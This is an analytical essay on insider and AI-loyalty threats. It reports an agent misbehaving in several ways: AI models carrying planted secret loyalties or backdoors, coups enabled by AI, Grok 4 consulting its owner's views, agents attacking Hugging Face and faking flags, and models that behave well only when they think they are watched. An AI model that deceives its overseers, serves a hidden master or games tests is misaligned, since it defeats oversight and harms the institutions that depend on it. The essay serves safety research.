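In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI assistant called Diella his minister for public procurement. He said Diella would help make public tenders "100% free of corruption", according to Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that a criminal investigation three months later led to measures against eight people, including the director and deputy director of the government agency that had developed Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some of them in cash hidden in wine boxes, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*.

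These are accusations, and they concern tenders, not tampering with Diella. But they show a weakness in Rama's promise. A bidder who can't bribe an AI minister can try to bribe the people who build and run it, and one of them may be able to change every decision it makes. Trust displacement has the same weakness, because it removes access from many employees but increases what an attacker gains by corrupting the few who control the model.

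In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine an extreme case of this problem, the seizure of a state. Anyone attempting a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and can be stopped if enough of them refuse. If AI systems do the work of those people, a coup leader may no longer need their consent. The three identify these dangers: AI workforces openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the abilities that a coup requires.

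*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that made the model. In the paper's scenario, a few people with access to training plant the loyalty, the model passes its tests, and governments and armies adopt it. If AI systems by then do much of the work of building their successors, the model can pass its loyalty on to them. Eventually, systems that many institutions rely on act for one person. In terms of the clerks' example, all the copies fail at once, in the kind of work where that does the most harm.

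*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains why a secretly loyal model is worse than one with an ordinary backdoor. The maker of a backdoor has to choose the trigger and the behaviour in advance, whereas a loyal model could judge for itself when to act and what to do. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats the two as ends of a range, from a fixed trigger that sets off a fixed action to a model that continually assesses its situation and chooses its own actions.

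One reply is that nobody has built a model with the dangerous kind of secret loyalty. A reader of *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argued that a secret loyalty is only a change of persona under certain conditions, which researchers can already produce with little training. The response was that imitating a known figure on cue is far from planning strategically for someone's benefit. This is sound, but it means that the threat depends on abilities that the experiments have not demonstrated. Lamerton and Roger's models, for example, favoured a particular politician only in narrow circumstances.

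Another reply is that the developer can catch the plotters. According to the online summary of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, monitoring the training data detected the planted loyalties that were hard to find from outside. Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits, strong information security, and rules on how governments and armies may use AI. These measures work much better against a lone engineer than against a chief executive who appoints the auditors. Forethought lists as an open question whether anyone could detect and remove a loyalty afterwards if these measures fail.

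The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* estimates the chance of AI-enabled coups at about 10 percent over 30 years. No record of past cases supports this number, and it covers all three dangers together, so it is little help in judging how likely secret loyalties are.

Behaviour that looks like loyalty has already appeared in a product. The position paper on secret loyalties mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits xAI's Grok 4, which users caught searching for Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. They found the behaviour because the searches were visible. xAI said the model had inferred that it should match its maker's views, in which case nobody planted the behaviour.

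### Misconduct without an attacker

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists foreign hackers, company employees and misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, among those who might plant a loyalty. Nobody has to bribe a misaligned model, so the attacker-resources view is of little use here. The formula for when an attack is profitable assumes an attacker who bears the cost *C* and fears the penalty *F*, and in this case there is none. Making jailbreaks a thousand times more expensive would not affect a model that misbehaves unprompted, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

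The closest human parallel is the volunteer, but an employer who finds one disloyal clerk can reasonably hope that the others are loyal, and can't hope the same about copies of a model. Testing is harder too. A red-teamer looking for jailbreaks assumes that the model will respond to a given input the same way during the test and afterwards. That assumption fails if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. While OpenAI's agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, they held back from submitting the flags they had faked.

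In his main argument, Shlegeris sets this problem aside by assuming that the monitoring models are trustworthy. He adds that a company could use the same methods on models it does not trust, with trusted models watching them as they would watch staff. Untrusted models would be easier to monitor than staff in one respect, because a model can be observed all the time, while a spy goes home in the evening and can study the latest jailbreaks. Limits on what an agent may do also work whether an attacker has hijacked it or it is acting on its own. But a company that replaces its staff to get rid of disloyal insiders still needs a reason to believe that the models are loyal, and knowing what resources an attacker would need to corrupt them does not provide one.
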